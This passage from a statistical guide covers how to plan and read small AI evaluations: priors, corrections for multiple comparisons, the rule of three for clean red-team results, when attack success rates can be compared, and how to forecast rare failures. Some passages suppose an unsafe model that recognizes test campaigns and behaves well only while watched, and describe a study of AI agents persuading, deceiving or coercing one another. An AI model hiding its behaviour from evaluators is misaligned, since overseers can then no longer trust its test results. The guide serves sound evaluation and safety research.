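Part of the disagreement is about whether to count observations per group or in total. The GAIA example has ten repeats per task and model, but 11,650 observations in total. The estimate for each task can draw on data from 164 others, and the spread between tasks is easy to estimate. This supports the claim for small groups within a large data set, but it provides little evidence about a study with only twelve units in total. Unlike Bowyer and colleagues and Arawjo, the paper also doesn't test its intervals on simulated data with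 known answers.

With few groups, the data hardly determine how much to pool. In the example with five kinds of task, the estimated variance of the true differences was 290, but its 95% interval, based on only five rates, runs from zero to about 3,900. The share w could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 0.95, and a Bayesian model's estimate of the spread depends largely on its prior.

A narrow prior on the spread between groups can drastically change the estimates when samples are small. For their comparison of coding and reasoning, Luettgau and colleagues used a prior under which the spread between domains is rarely more than 0.2 on the log-odds scale, or about 5 percentage points near a success rate of 50%. They had thousands of questions, which was enough data to outweigh the prior. If a team used the same prior for the five kinds of task with ten attempts each, all five estimates would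 be within about 2 points of 50%, although the observed rates run from 20 to 80%. The estimates would be very stable, but mainly because the model gave the data little weight.

The prior also matters when there is only one effect to estimate. Suppose the comparison of six copies with six gives a difference of 14 points with a standard error of 5.8. The table shows the estimates from combining this result with each of three bell-shaped priors centered on zero, treating the noise as known.

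| Standard deviation of the prior | Estimated effect | Probability that flawed data do harm |
|---|---|---|
| 50 points | 13.8 points | 99% |
| 10 points | 10.5 points | 98% |
| 5 points | 6.0 points | 94% |

All three analyses suggest harm, but their estimates of its size differ by a factor of more than two. The narrow prior corrects the exaggeration that affects significant results from underpowered studies if large effects are rare, but it understates a serious problem if they are common.

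Bowyer and colleagues use uniform priors so that the data alone determine the error bars, and they warn that informative priors can be arbitrary. Luettgau and colleagues reply that a uniform prior is often unreasonable, because evaluators usually know something about a model's likely performance, and that an explicit prior is at least open to criticism. They recommend using mildly informative priors and checking what a prior implies before fitting the model. Both positions are defensible, but the choice of prior affects the result in a study of twelve units, so such a study should fix its prior before collecting data and show the result under at least one other prior.

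The framework's rule for equivalence is more questionable. Luettgau and colleagues treat two models' performance as equivalent if the narrower of their intervals lies entirely within the wider one. But if one model solves 5 of 10 tasks and another solves 60 of 100, the Wilson intervals are 24 to 76% and 50 to 69%. The second lies within the first only because ten tasks give such a wide interval, and the true rates could easily differ by 20 points. To show equivalence, an evaluator needs an interval for the difference in success rates that excludes every difference large enough to matter.

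### Several comparisons at once

If the laboratory measures twenty independent kinds of misbehavior and the flawed data affect none of them, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. In a small study, this makes real effects much harder to detect. With ten outcomes and six copies in each group, it raises the minimum detectable effect from 1.8 to about 2.6 standard deviations.

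Other corrections lose less power. For several intervals at once, Arawjo recommends the Šidák correction, which is slightly less strict than Bonferroni. For p-values with fewer than 30 items, he recommends Shaffer's procedure, which relaxes the threshold as it rejects hypotheses. With 30 or more items, he generally prefers the Romano–Wolf procedure, which also accounts for the correlation between tests.

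His comparison of eight prompts for sorting support tickets shows how much data such a study needs. With 20 tickets, the prompt with the highest score was suboptimal 43% of the time. After correction for the 28 pairwise comparisons, the analysis could rule out the worst prompt in only 3% of samples of 20 tickets, compared with 97% of samples of 80.

Luettgau and colleagues state that a hierarchical model needs no correction for multiple comparisons because it estimates all the effects together. Partial pooling does pull extreme results, which are the most likely to be false alarms, toward the average. But this protection depends on how well the model estimates the spread of the effects, and in a small study that estimate comes largely from the prior. It also doesn't cover outcomes that the laboratory analyzed outside the model.

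## Red-team tests for rare failures

Pass-or-fail results provide the least information when failures are rare, because most tests pass. Suppose a laboratory puts 520 harmful requests to a model before releasing it and gets no harmful answer. The value of this result depends on whether the laboratory wants an upper limit on the model's failure rate, a comparison with another model, or proof that a certain failure can happen at all. These goals require very different amounts of testing.

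| Question | For a rate of 1% | For a rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Is the failure rate below this value? | 299 trials without a failure | 2,995 trials without a failure |
| Does a new model fail half as often as one with this rate? | About 3,700 trials per model | About 37,000 trials per model |
| Is the failure possible? | One reproduced failure | One reproduced failure |

The upper limits hold with 95% confidence, and the comparisons have 80% power in a one-sided test at the 5% level.

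### The rule of three

If a model fails at a rate p and the trials are independent, it passes one trial with probability 1 − p and n trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound after a clean result is the rate at which this probability is only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 520 trials the bound is 0.57%, or one failure in 174 trials. The bound is about 3/n because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small, and ln(0.05) is about −3.0.

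This rule of three goes back to a 1983 medical paper by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who have seen no cases of a particular complication in more than 30 patients. With ten trials, the rule gives an upper bound of 30%, while the exact bound is 26%.

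One failure in 520 trials raises the bound to 0.91%. With one failure, the laboratory needs 473 trials instead of 299 to get the bound below 1%. It should fix the number of trials in advance, because a team that keeps testing until it has 299 clean trials in a row will eventually get them from almost any model.

The bound covers only failures that the evaluators notice. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, therefore calls for checking how thorough the detection methods were before applying the rule. If an AI judge recognizes only 60% of harmful answers, the observed failure rate is 0.6 times the true rate, so the bound on the true rate after 520 clean trials rises from 0.57% to 0.96%.

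An upper bound is also a poor substitute for an estimate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such bounds compounds their pessimism. Suppose the laboratory tests ten kinds of failure with 520 prompts each and finds none. Adding the ten bounds gives a total failure rate of up to 5.7%. But the probability of finding no failures in all ten tests depends almost entirely on the sum of the ten rates, so the 95% bound for that sum is still only about 0.58%.

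*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) recommends a full Bayesian analysis for decisions, with a prior based on existing knowledge, because priors meant to be neutral can give different estimates. After 0 failures in 520 trials, the posterior mean failure rate is 0.19% under a uniform prior and 0.10% under the Jeffreys prior.

### False certification

In a July 2026 preprint, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Bandana Kaur of APIsec Research Labs, part of a security company, applies the same formula to safety tests. The probability of false certification, in which a model with an unacceptable true failure rate p shows no failures in n tests, is (1 − p)ⁿ.

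| True failure rate | 520 trials | 2,100 trials | 10,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| 0.1% | 59% | 12% | Almost 0% |
| 0.01% | 95% | 81% | 37% |

To keep the probability of seeing no failures below 5%, a test needs at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) trials, where p is the failure rate. That is 299 trials for a rate of 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. Kaur's arithmetic is correct, but the failure rates are assumptions and the formula requires independent trials. Prompts written from a common template are not independent, so they are equivalent to fewer trials (the design effect).

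False certification is the probability that a bad model passes. A laboratory usually wants to know the probability that a model is bad given that it passed, which also depends on how likely the model was thought to be bad before the test.

### How far a clean result should change a belief

Suppose the laboratory considers two hypotheses, that the model fails at a rate p or that it fails half as often. The likelihood ratio of a result is its probability under the higher rate divided by its probability under the lower one. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the updated odds. For a clean result it is

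[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

A test of 520 prompts has a 0.54% chance of finding no failures if the true failure rate is 1%, and a 7.4% chance if the rate is 0.5%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.073. After a clean result, someone who started with even odds between the two rates would consider the higher one 7% likely. If the rates were 0.1% and 0.05% instead, the ratio would be 0.77, and the probability of the higher rate would fall only from 50% to 44%.

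If exactly one of the n trials fails, the ratio is twice what n − 1 clean trials would give, because a failure is twice as likely under the higher rate. The next table shows both results as odds.

| Higher rate | No failure in 520 | One failure in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14 to 1 for the lower rate | 7 to 1 for the lower rate |
| 0.5% | 3.7 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.8 to 1 for the lower rate |
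| 0.1% | 1.3 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.5 to 1 for the higher rate |
| 0.01% | 1.03 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.9 to 1 for the higher rate |

Kaur calculates that the two results are equally strong evidence when p is about ln 2/n, or 0.13% for 520 prompts. One failure is stronger evidence than a clean result below this rate and weaker evidence above it. Kaur's calculation is correct but easy to misread, because at rates above about 0.27% both results favor the lower rate. A model that fails 1% of the time would produce about five failures in 520 trials, so a single failure is surprisingly few.

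The amount of evidence needed depends on how harmful a mistake would be. A regulator who starts from even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one needs a likelihood ratio of 0.01. That takes 915 clean trials if the higher rate is 1%, but 92,097 if it is 0.01%. With 100,000 prompts, a clean result cannot halve the odds that the model is unsafe once the rate is below about 0.0014%. For failures that rare, showing that a model is safe requires evidence other than clean test results.

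The calculation changes when the question is whether a failure is possible at all. One confirmed failure is enough to show that it is, because none could occur if the true rate were zero. No number of clean trials can prove that the rate is zero.

A failure found in a red-team test has to be genuine to count. *The First Positive*, a paper on medical testing, considers a condition that affects one person in 250,000. If a test for it gives just one false alarm per 13,000 healthy people, fewer than 5% of positive results are real. An AI judge that looks for very rare failures has the same problem, so people should check any answer it flags, and the team should try to reproduce the failure.

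### Comparing two failure rates

To detect a difference between two failure rates p₁ and p₂ with 80% power in a one-sided test, an evaluator needs about

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

prompts per model. For rates of 1% and 0.5% this is about 3,700, or 4,670 for a two-sided test. A suite of 520 prompts can therefore bound a model's rate below 1% and still be far too small to show that a new version has halved it.

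The eight suites in Kaur's audit have at most 2,100 prompts, so their power to detect this halving was only 15% to 59%. The suites at the two ends of that range, XSTest and SafetyBench, don't count harmful answers. XSTest uses 250 harmless prompts to measure whether a model refuses too often, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used sets of harmful requests, had 23% and 19% power. At an assumed failure rate of 8%, half of the suites had adequate power.

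These figures assume that the two models' answers are independent, but evaluators normally give both models the same prompts. In the most favorable case, where the new model fails only on prompts that the old one also fails, about 1,300 shared prompts would be enough for 80% power.

According to Kaur, Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 held-out prompts led to a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. That is 1.2% of prompts, with a 95% interval from 0.3% to 3.1%. But users receive individual responses, and the model gave five to each prompt, or 1,640 in total. The failure rate per response was 0.24% if each flagged prompt had one bad response and 1.2% if all five were bad. The card reported that about half of the responses were affected in one of the four cases, so the rate lies between these limits.

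Anthropic's announcement *Claude 2* described the model as "2x better" at giving harmless responses than Claude 1.3. If this had meant a drop from eight to four flagged prompts out of 328, Fisher's exact test would have given a p-value of about 0.4.

Some recent tests are larger. Anthropic ran about 4,100 simulated sessions with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and had another AI model check them for eight kinds of misleading behavior. If one kind never appeared in that many independent sessions, the upper bound on its rate would be 0.07%.

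### Campaigns and controls

In an adaptive campaign, an expert or an automated system chooses each probe based on the earlier answers, so a poor early choice can misdirect all the later ones. Because the probes depend on each other, a hundred of them are one trial, and counting them separately would be pseudoreplication. To get a second trial, the evaluator has to start again with a different person or seed and without access to the first campaign's results.

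A red-team campaign succeeds with probability q₁ against an unsafe system and q₀ against an acceptable one. If a campaign fails, the likelihood ratio of unsafe to acceptable is (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀). With a q₁ of 0.9 and a q₀ of 0.1, this is 0.1/0.9, so one failed campaign favors the hypothesis that the system is acceptable by 9 to 1. Kaur calculates that a fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide as much evidence that a failure rate of 0.1% has halved.

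If q₁ is still 0.9 but q₀ is 0.85, the ratio is 0.1/0.15, or only 1.5 to 1.

| Success against unsafe system | Success against acceptable system | One failed campaign | Five failed campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 9 to 1 | 59,049 to 1 |
| 90% | 85% | 1.5 to 1 | 7.6 to 1 |
| 90% | 90% | No evidence | No evidence |

Five failed campaigns of the less discriminating kind provide less evidence than one failed campaign of the more discriminating kind, although both kinds have the same success rate against unsafe systems. A successful campaign favors the unsafe system by 9 to 1 in the first row but by only 1.06 to 1 in the second. A loose criterion for success can produce a high q₀ because harmless answers meet it. The rates in the table are illustrative and have not been measured for a real procedure.

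To estimate q₁, the evaluator needs a positive control, a system known to have the dangerous behavior. Without one, a failed campaign might only mean the red team was unskilled. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build suitable systems but almost never report how often their procedures succeed against them. To estimate q₀, the evaluator also needs an acceptable system, which is harder to obtain because someone has to establish that it is acceptable.

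Small samples also make estimates from the controls imprecise. If nine of ten campaigns succeed against the positive control, the Wilson interval for q₁ runs from 60% to 98%. With a q₀ of 10%, the likelihood ratio in favor of safety after one failed campaign against the real target could then be anywhere from about 2 to 50. The positive control must also resemble the kind of unsafe model the test is meant to detect. A model with no safety training may fail immediately, while one that hides its behavior would be much harder to catch, so a q₁ measured on the first would be too high for the second.

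### When attack success rates are comparable

Red-team studies often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that elicit harmful behavior. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that these rates often do not support claims that one system is safer or one attack method stronger than another. They consider a comparison meaningful only if the rates estimate comparable quantities and the tests measure those quantities accurately.

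Chouldechova and colleagues examine a study in which a new method had a success rate of 89% and an established one 31%. For the new method, a scoring model chose the most promising of 392 responses to each prompt, while the established method had only one response. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, the probability that at least one of 392 is harmful is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another.

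They then tested repetition alone by putting 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B fifty times each, and 83% of the requests produced at least one answer judged harmful. In an earlier study, the best of 17 specialized methods had reached 88% on this model, and most had stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the numbers are only roughly comparable, but any method that gets fifty attempts should have to beat fifty plain repetitions.

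A high success rate is weak evidence of danger when the prompts ask for information that the providers' rules allow, as some of those 160 "harmful" requests did. Of ten prompts about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues considered one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two clearly permitted.

Judges also make different errors on different systems. If a system's true success rate is α, the expected measured rate is

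TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags and FPR is the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. Suppose α is 50% for two systems. A judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% on one system would report 60%. With 76% and 16% on the other, it would report 46%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both, and the systems are equally safe.

When failures are rare, false alarms make up most of the measured failure rate. Suppose a system fails 0.1% of the time, and the judge catches 90% of failures but wrongly flags 1% of safe responses. The measured rate is then about 1.1%, more than ten times the true rate. An equally safe system whose style raises the judge's false positive rate to 2% would appear almost twice as dangerous. Evaluators should therefore measure a judge's errors separately for each system.

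Chouldechova and colleagues drew their cases from well-known studies, not from a random sample, so they show that these problems affect prominent work but not how common they are. Their argument doesn't undermine the use of red-teaming to show that a failure exists, since finding one real example is enough, however the success rate is interpreted.

### When the test differs from real use

A bound from a test applies only to the mixture of prompts in that test. Suppose 2% of real requests are of a kind the test omits. After a clean result on 520 prompts, the overall failure rate could be as high as 2% + 0.98 × 0.57%, or about 2.6%, because the model might fail on every omitted request. Testing more prompts of the same kind would not bring the upper bound below 2%.

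Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 queries from real users and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. This is weak evidence against the benchmarks, because the queries represent ordinary use and the benchmarks are meant to resemble attacks. Judging whether they do would require a large public collection of real attacks, which Kaur could not find.

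Small changes in a prompt's wording can greatly change how often a model fails. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to evade safeguards. For one request, the worst rewording raised Llama-3.1-8B's estimated rate of harmful answers from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. If a laboratory trains its model to refuse the prompts it failed on and then repeats the same test, a pass may show only that the model has learned to refuse those wordings.

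A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an unsafe model recognizes all campaigns of a certain kind and behaves well throughout. Otherwise, each campaign succeeds against it 90% of the time, compared with 10% against an acceptable model. The probability that two campaigns both fail is then 10.9% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1²) if the model is unsafe and 81% (0.9²) if it is acceptable. Two failures therefore favor safety by 7.4 to 1, instead of the 81 to 1 that would apply if an unsafe model never recognized the campaigns. Further failures don't raise this ratio, because an unsafe model that recognizes these campaigns would make all of them fail.

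A positive control doesn't solve this problem unless it recognizes tests as well as the target does.

### Extrapolating to rarer failures

A model that answers billions of requests will fail in ways that a test of a few thousand prompts is unlikely to find. Several recent methods try to predict these failures by estimating the probability of failure on each prompt instead of recording a pass or fail.

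Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how likely each test prompt is to elicit a given behavior and study how the highest probability grows with the number of prompts. They transform each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the number of prompts. They then extend the line to predict the highest probability in a larger set of prompts.

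As a simplified example, suppose the highest probability is typically one in a million among 100 prompts and one in 10,000 among 1,000 prompts. Written as a power of ten, the exponent shrinks by a third, from −6 to −4. On the fitted line, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in prompts, to −2.7 at 10,000 and −1.8 at 100,000. The forecast probability for 100,000 prompts is therefore about 1.7%. It would be about 6% if the second value had been three times as high, and about 0.3% if it had been a third as high.

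Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast risk for 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all settings for the single worst prompt, 72% of forecasts were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The researchers mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful text, which takes little computation but misses other harmful answers. They extrapolated over at most three orders of magnitude and assumed that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts.

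Such forecasts need good estimates of small probabilities, and plain sampling is slow. In Angell and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 requests when each was asked once, and to 74% when each was asked 10,000 times. They instead use importance sampling, drawing answers from an altered version of the model that misbehaves more often. They then weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If 100 of 500 answers are harmful and each harmful answer was 1,000 times as likely under the altered model, the estimated rate is (100/500)/1,000, or 0.02%.

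Sampling from an altered model matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires a reliable judge and access to the model's weights, and it can miss failures that the altered model rarely produces. The plain-sampling check used 10,000 answers per request, so it can't confirm the smallest estimates, one of which is 5 in a trillion.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples from the original model instead of an altered one. It repeatedly shifts effort toward partly written answers that seem likely to end in a failure. If one answer in 100 starts badly and one in 100 of those ends in a failure, the overall rate is one in 10,000, but the evaluator only has to estimate two rates of 1%. The method uses the model's internal activity to recognize bad starts,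 so a failure that gives no early sign would remain hard to find.

An estimator can also return exactly zero for the rarest failures when it finds no examples of them. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that this often happens with one method that searches for failure-triggering inputs. To compare estimators, the paper proposes a scoring rule that stays finite when an estimate is zero and can penalize underestimates more than overestimates.

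Forecasts for repeated attempts depend on whether an attacker changes the request. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) assumes that success probabilities follow a beta distribution across requests. Suppose its parameters are 0.5 and 49.5, which gives an average success probability of 1%. A thousand attempts on a thousand different requests would almost certainly include a success, but a thousand attempts on one randomly chosen request would have only about a 78% chance of including one, because many requests have success probabilities far below the average. The forecast for a single request therefore depends on the shape of the distribution near zero, where a small test has the least data.

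The same distinction weakens an encouraging result from Angell and colleagues, who used 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests to accurately predict the worst cases among the other 70%. Because each original request had 25 rewordings and the split was random, nearly every original request appears in both sets. The result therefore supports forecasts about new wordings of known requests much more strongly than forecasts about new kinds of request.

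## Planning a small study step by step

The laboratory wants to know whether flawed training data make its model misbehave, and it has the budget to train about twelve copies. Before training any, it should write down a claim that the results could contradict, such as "Fine-tuning this base model on wholly flawed data gives a higher average rate of unwanted answers than fine-tuning it on clean data." This claim is about a way of training one base model, so the experimental unit is the trained copy, and the prompts are repeated measurements of each copy.

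### The smallest effect that matters

Suppose the laboratory can buy cleaner data, but the price is worth paying only if wholly flawed data raise the rate by at least 20 percentage points. Then 20 points is the smallest effect that matters. This number has to come from the decision. If a team first calculates what effect it can detect and then calls that the smallest effect of interest, its study will pass the power check whatever its size.

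It also helps to know which effects are plausible. For their experiments on rounded buttons, Kohavi and colleagues looked through collections of similar tests and polled practitioners. They ran the poll during the first two experiments, before any results were available. The 87 experienced respondents predicted an average lift of 0.87%, with a median of 0.1%. The team had planned both experiments to detect a 2% lift. When neither gave a significant result, the team publicly lowered the target to 0.5% before starting the third.

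### Estimating the noise

In a pilot, the laboratory trains four copies on wholly flawed data, each with a different seed, to measure how much their rates vary. The pilot also shows whether such copies still answer coherently. Suppose the measured rates have a standard deviation of 11 points. By the variance formula for an arm's mean, a true standard deviation of 10 points between copies would produce that figure with 100 prompts per copy.

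Four copies give a very uncertain estimate of the spread, with a 95% interval from 6 to 41 points, so the minimum detectable effect of any design is uncertain by the same factor. The pilot also requires a third as much training as the main study. If the laboratory has kept old fine-tuning runs that differ only in their seed, they can provide an estimate without new training. With twenty such runs, the interval would narrow to 8 to 16 points. When only a small pilot is available, it is prudent to plan with a larger spread than the pilot gave.

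### Choosing between two designs

With six clean copies and six wholly flawed ones, the difference between the two means has a standard error of

11 × √(1/6 + 1/6) ≈ 6.4 points.

The design has 80% power for a difference of about 3.1 standard errors, or 20 points. With two copies at each of six evenly spaced doses, the estimated effect over the full range has a standard error of

11 / √(12 × 0.117) ≈ 9.3 points,

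where 0.117 is the variance of the doses on a scale from 0 to 1. A fitted line then detects an effect of about 29 points with 80% power. If the true effect is 20 points, the second design finds it only about half the time.

In return, the second design gives some information about every part of the range. It can reveal a large hump, and researchers can use its replicates to check whether the line fits. If the line is right, it estimates the rate at a 20% dose with a standard error of about 4 points, compared with 8 points when using only the two copies trained at that dose.

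That would be worth the loss if the laboratory already knew that wholly flawed data do harm and had to decide how much flawed data to tolerate. Even then the answer would be rough, because the difference between the means at any two doses has a standard error of 11 points, so only a very large jump would show where the harm begins. The claim at the start of the plan is only about clean and wholly flawed data, so the laboratory should put six copies at each extreme. This placement also gives the most power for any curve that never reverses direction.

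### Calculating power by simulation

The formulas above assume a simple test and equal noise at every dose. Simulation works for any design that the laboratory can describe in code:

1. Assume a curve, such as a rate that rises in a straight line from 12% to 32%.
2. Give each copy a true rate, which is the curve's value at its dose plus a random deviation with a standard deviation of 10 points.
3. Draw 100 answers from each copy at its true rate and record the share of unwanted ones.
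4. Run exactly the analysis in the plan and note whether the result is significant.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 at least 1,000 times. The share of significant results is the power.
6. Repeat everything with other plausible curves, other variances and other designs.

With 1,000 repetitions, an estimated power of 80% has a standard error of 1.3 points. Running the simulation once with a flat curve is a useful check on the planned analysis. About 5% of the results should then be significant, and a much higher share means the analysis is faulty.

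The simulation also reveals problems that are easy to miss when using a formula. If the rates are drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 12% and a standard deviation of 10 points, more than one clean copy in ten would get a negative rate in step 2. The laboratory can instead use a beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 100%.

The table shows the approximate power that such a simulation would give if the noise were bell-shaped, with a standard deviation of 11 points at every dose.

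| Assumed curve | Six copies at each extreme | Two copies at each of six doses, slope test |
|---|---|---|
| Straight rise of 20 points | 81% | 49% |
| Rise of 20 points that levels off (each step halves the remaining gap) | 81% | 40% |
| Jump of 20 points at the last dose | 81% | 20% |
| Rise of 20 points to the fourth dose, then a fall at the same pace | 16% | 9% |

A plan that reports only the first row would make the second design look better than it is. The last row shows that neither design is useful for a hump of this size, so a laboratory that expects such a hump needs more copies.

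*How Many Samples Do We Need?* (Basile, Sarvazyan and González, 2026) presents sk-power, an open-source Python library that simulates language-processing evaluations, estimates minimum detectable effects and assesses whether reported gains are reliable. Whatever tool the laboratory uses, it has to simulate copies as well as answers, or its power estimate will not apply to the planned study.

### A simulated power analysis in practice

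In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) used simulation to plan a study of whether AI agents can persuade, deceive or coerce each other. In most of their environments, one agent asks for approval of a flawed proposal, and another checks it against a policy. They paired each of six influencing models with each of three target models, which makes 18 pairs. A cell is one pair in one environment.

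The researchers took the variances from an early pilot in a single environment, where the target approved 4.8% of proposals without undue influence. Because they expected the other environments to vary more, they multiplied the pilot's estimates by 1.5. Each simulation drew shifts for scenarios and model pairs, kept all approval rates between 1% and 99%, generated approvals and ran the same regression as the main analysis. They had not piloted deception, so they used the coercion values for it.

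The study has two planned analyses. The first includes all conversations, with 100 per scenario in each arm. The second includes only conversations in which the agents followed their instructions and the influencing agent, if prompted to influence the target, tried to do so. The power calculation assumes 40 of these per scenario in each arm. The table shows the smallest effects on approval that each analysis can detect with at least 80% power.

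| Estimate | All conversations | Filtered conversations |
|---|---|---|
| One pair, environment with three scenarios | 13–14 points | 22 points |
| One pair, environment with one scenario | 24–25 points | None below 40 points |
| All pairs, environment with one scenario | 6–7 points | 9–10 points |
| All pairs, three environments together | 2 points | 3 points |

The entry "none below 40 points" applies to two environments, a review of research methods and a negotiation over a meeting time. Much of the problem comes from the number of tests. With 216 cells, the Bonferroni correction lowers the significance level from 5% to 0.023%, which raises the smallest detectable effect from 2.8 to about 4.5 standard errors. With 40 conversations per arm and a 5% baseline, the usual formula gives a smallest detectable rise of about 22 points without the correction and close to 40 points with it. Smith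 and colleagues therefore base their conclusions from the filtered data on the pooled estimates.

The study sometimes ended up with less data than planned. In the three approval environments, the filter kept only 20% of the conversations in which the influencing agent had instructions to coerce, because models often refused or broke the rules. In one cell, only three such conversations remained. The estimated effect was 67 points, with an interval from 10 to 123 points, although an approval rate can't rise by more than 100 points. A plan should allow for units that drop out, especially when the treatment causes them to.

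The 2-point figure in the last row depends on 21,600 conversations, but these come from only six scenarios. The simulation assumed that the effect of persuasion varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of about 4 points, but in the full data the average effects in the three environments were 16, 27 and 10 points, a standard deviation of almost 9. The study gives very precise results for these six scenarios. If the claim is about approval tasks in general, the scenarios are the units of analysis, and six are too few to detect an average effect of 2 points.

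### Fixing the rules in advance

Preregistration means recording a dated plan before seeing the outcomes, but not all of the plan has to be published. Kohavi and colleagues could not publicly preregister their experiments because the details would have revealed confidential traffic figures, but they published their target effects and agreed on the duration with each site before starting. A laboratory with similar constraints can leave a dated copy of its plan with an outside party.

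Besides the claim, the unit and the doses, the plan for the twelve copies should settle these matters:

| Matter | Rule in the example |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Share of unwanted answers to the same 100 prompts |
| Grading | One version of the AI judge, which does not see the dose |
| Main test | Two-sided t-test on the twelve copy averages, at the 5% level |
| Failed runs | If training crashes, repeat it with a new seed; keep every copy that finishes |
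| Early looks | No test until all twelve copies have their scores |
| Other analyses | Report them as exploratory |

The rule about failed runs is easy to forget when a copy trained on flawed data gives bizarre answers and someone suggests that its training went wrong. They may be right, but a laboratory that checks for faults only in copies that give surprising answers will bias the comparison.

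### Looking at the results early

Testing for an effect after each batch and stopping as soon as the result is significant can save expensive units, but it raises the false alarm rate because each test is another chance for noise to produce a significant result. In a large study of a dose with no effect, testing at the 5% level after each of two equal batches produces a false alarm 8% of the time. The rate rises to 14% with five tests and 19% with ten.

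Group-sequential rules correct this by making each test stricter. For two looks, Pocock's rule requires a p-value below about 0.029 at both looks. The O'Brien–Fleming rule requires one below about 0.005 at the first look and 0.048 at the second, so it hardly affects the final test. Both rules keep the overall false-alarm rate near 5%, but the laboratory must choose the rule and number of looks in advance.

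Neither rule would save many copies here. After three copies in each group, the study could stop only if the groups differed by about 30 points under Pocock's rule or about 50 under O'Brien–Fleming. Pocock's rule would also reduce the power to detect a 20-point effect from 81% to somewhat over 70%. A study that stops early for a large effect usually overestimates it. Stopping because the study looks unlikely to find an effect can't create a false positive, but it reduces power somewhat.

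Always-valid p-values let researchers check their results as often as they like, which suits website tests where data arrive continuously, but they can still cause confusion. In one experiment by Kohavi and colleagues, the testing platform's always-valid p-value was 0.08, while the ordinary test on the final data gave 0.20. The platform's reported confidence had also risen and fallen, although according to its documentation it should only rise. The team had declared beforehand that it would use the ordinary test, so it did not have to choose between the two p-values.

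### Running and reporting the study

The laboratory assigns seeds to doses at random and alternates between clean and flawed copies, so that a change in the software or the judge affects both groups. Suppose the clean copies average 13% unwanted answers and the flawed ones 31%, with the spread the plan assumed. The report should give the difference of 18 percentage points, its 95% interval from 4 to 32 points, the p-value of 0.02, and the average for each of the twelve copies.

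This result is statistically significant, so the laboratory can conclude that wholly flawed data do harm. It can't conclude that they do enough harm to justify buying cleaner data, because that would take an effect of 20 points, and the interval extends well below and well above 20. A reader given only the p-value would not know this.

Official guidance does not yet cover a study of this kind. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the first public draft of AI 800-2 on January 30, 2026, with comments open until March 31. The draft covers choosing benchmarks, running evaluations, and analyzing and reporting results. It appears to have remained a draft, since *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a July 2026 guide from NAAIMES, a network of nine countries and the European Union, still links to the initial version.

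NAAIMES recommends using power analysis to judge whether a benchmark has enough items, and balancing power against budget when choosing the number of items and trials. But its guide doesn't cover red-team tests, the interpretation of results, or studies of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, such as the example with flawed data. A broader draft framework, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), was open for comments until October 6.

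Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) propose a format for the report in *Evaluation Cards*. They reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice and built a public tool that combines information on benchmarks, models and evaluation runs. Their framework lists preregistration and pilots among the things to document, but the cards leave such commitments to linked preregistration systems because published results seldom include them.

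Reuel and colleagues applied the tool to more than 100,000 results. In 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting needed for reproduction, such as the sampling temperature or the prompt template, was missing. Readers can't tell from these settings how many copies a laboratory trained, so it should also state the number of units at each dose.

### Why power calculated afterwards adds nothing

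When a result is not significant, researchers sometimes calculate the power their study would have had if the true effect equaled the observed one. This "observed power" is only another way of writing the p-value. If the estimate is z standard errors from zero, then in a large study

observed power ≈ Φ(z − 1.96),

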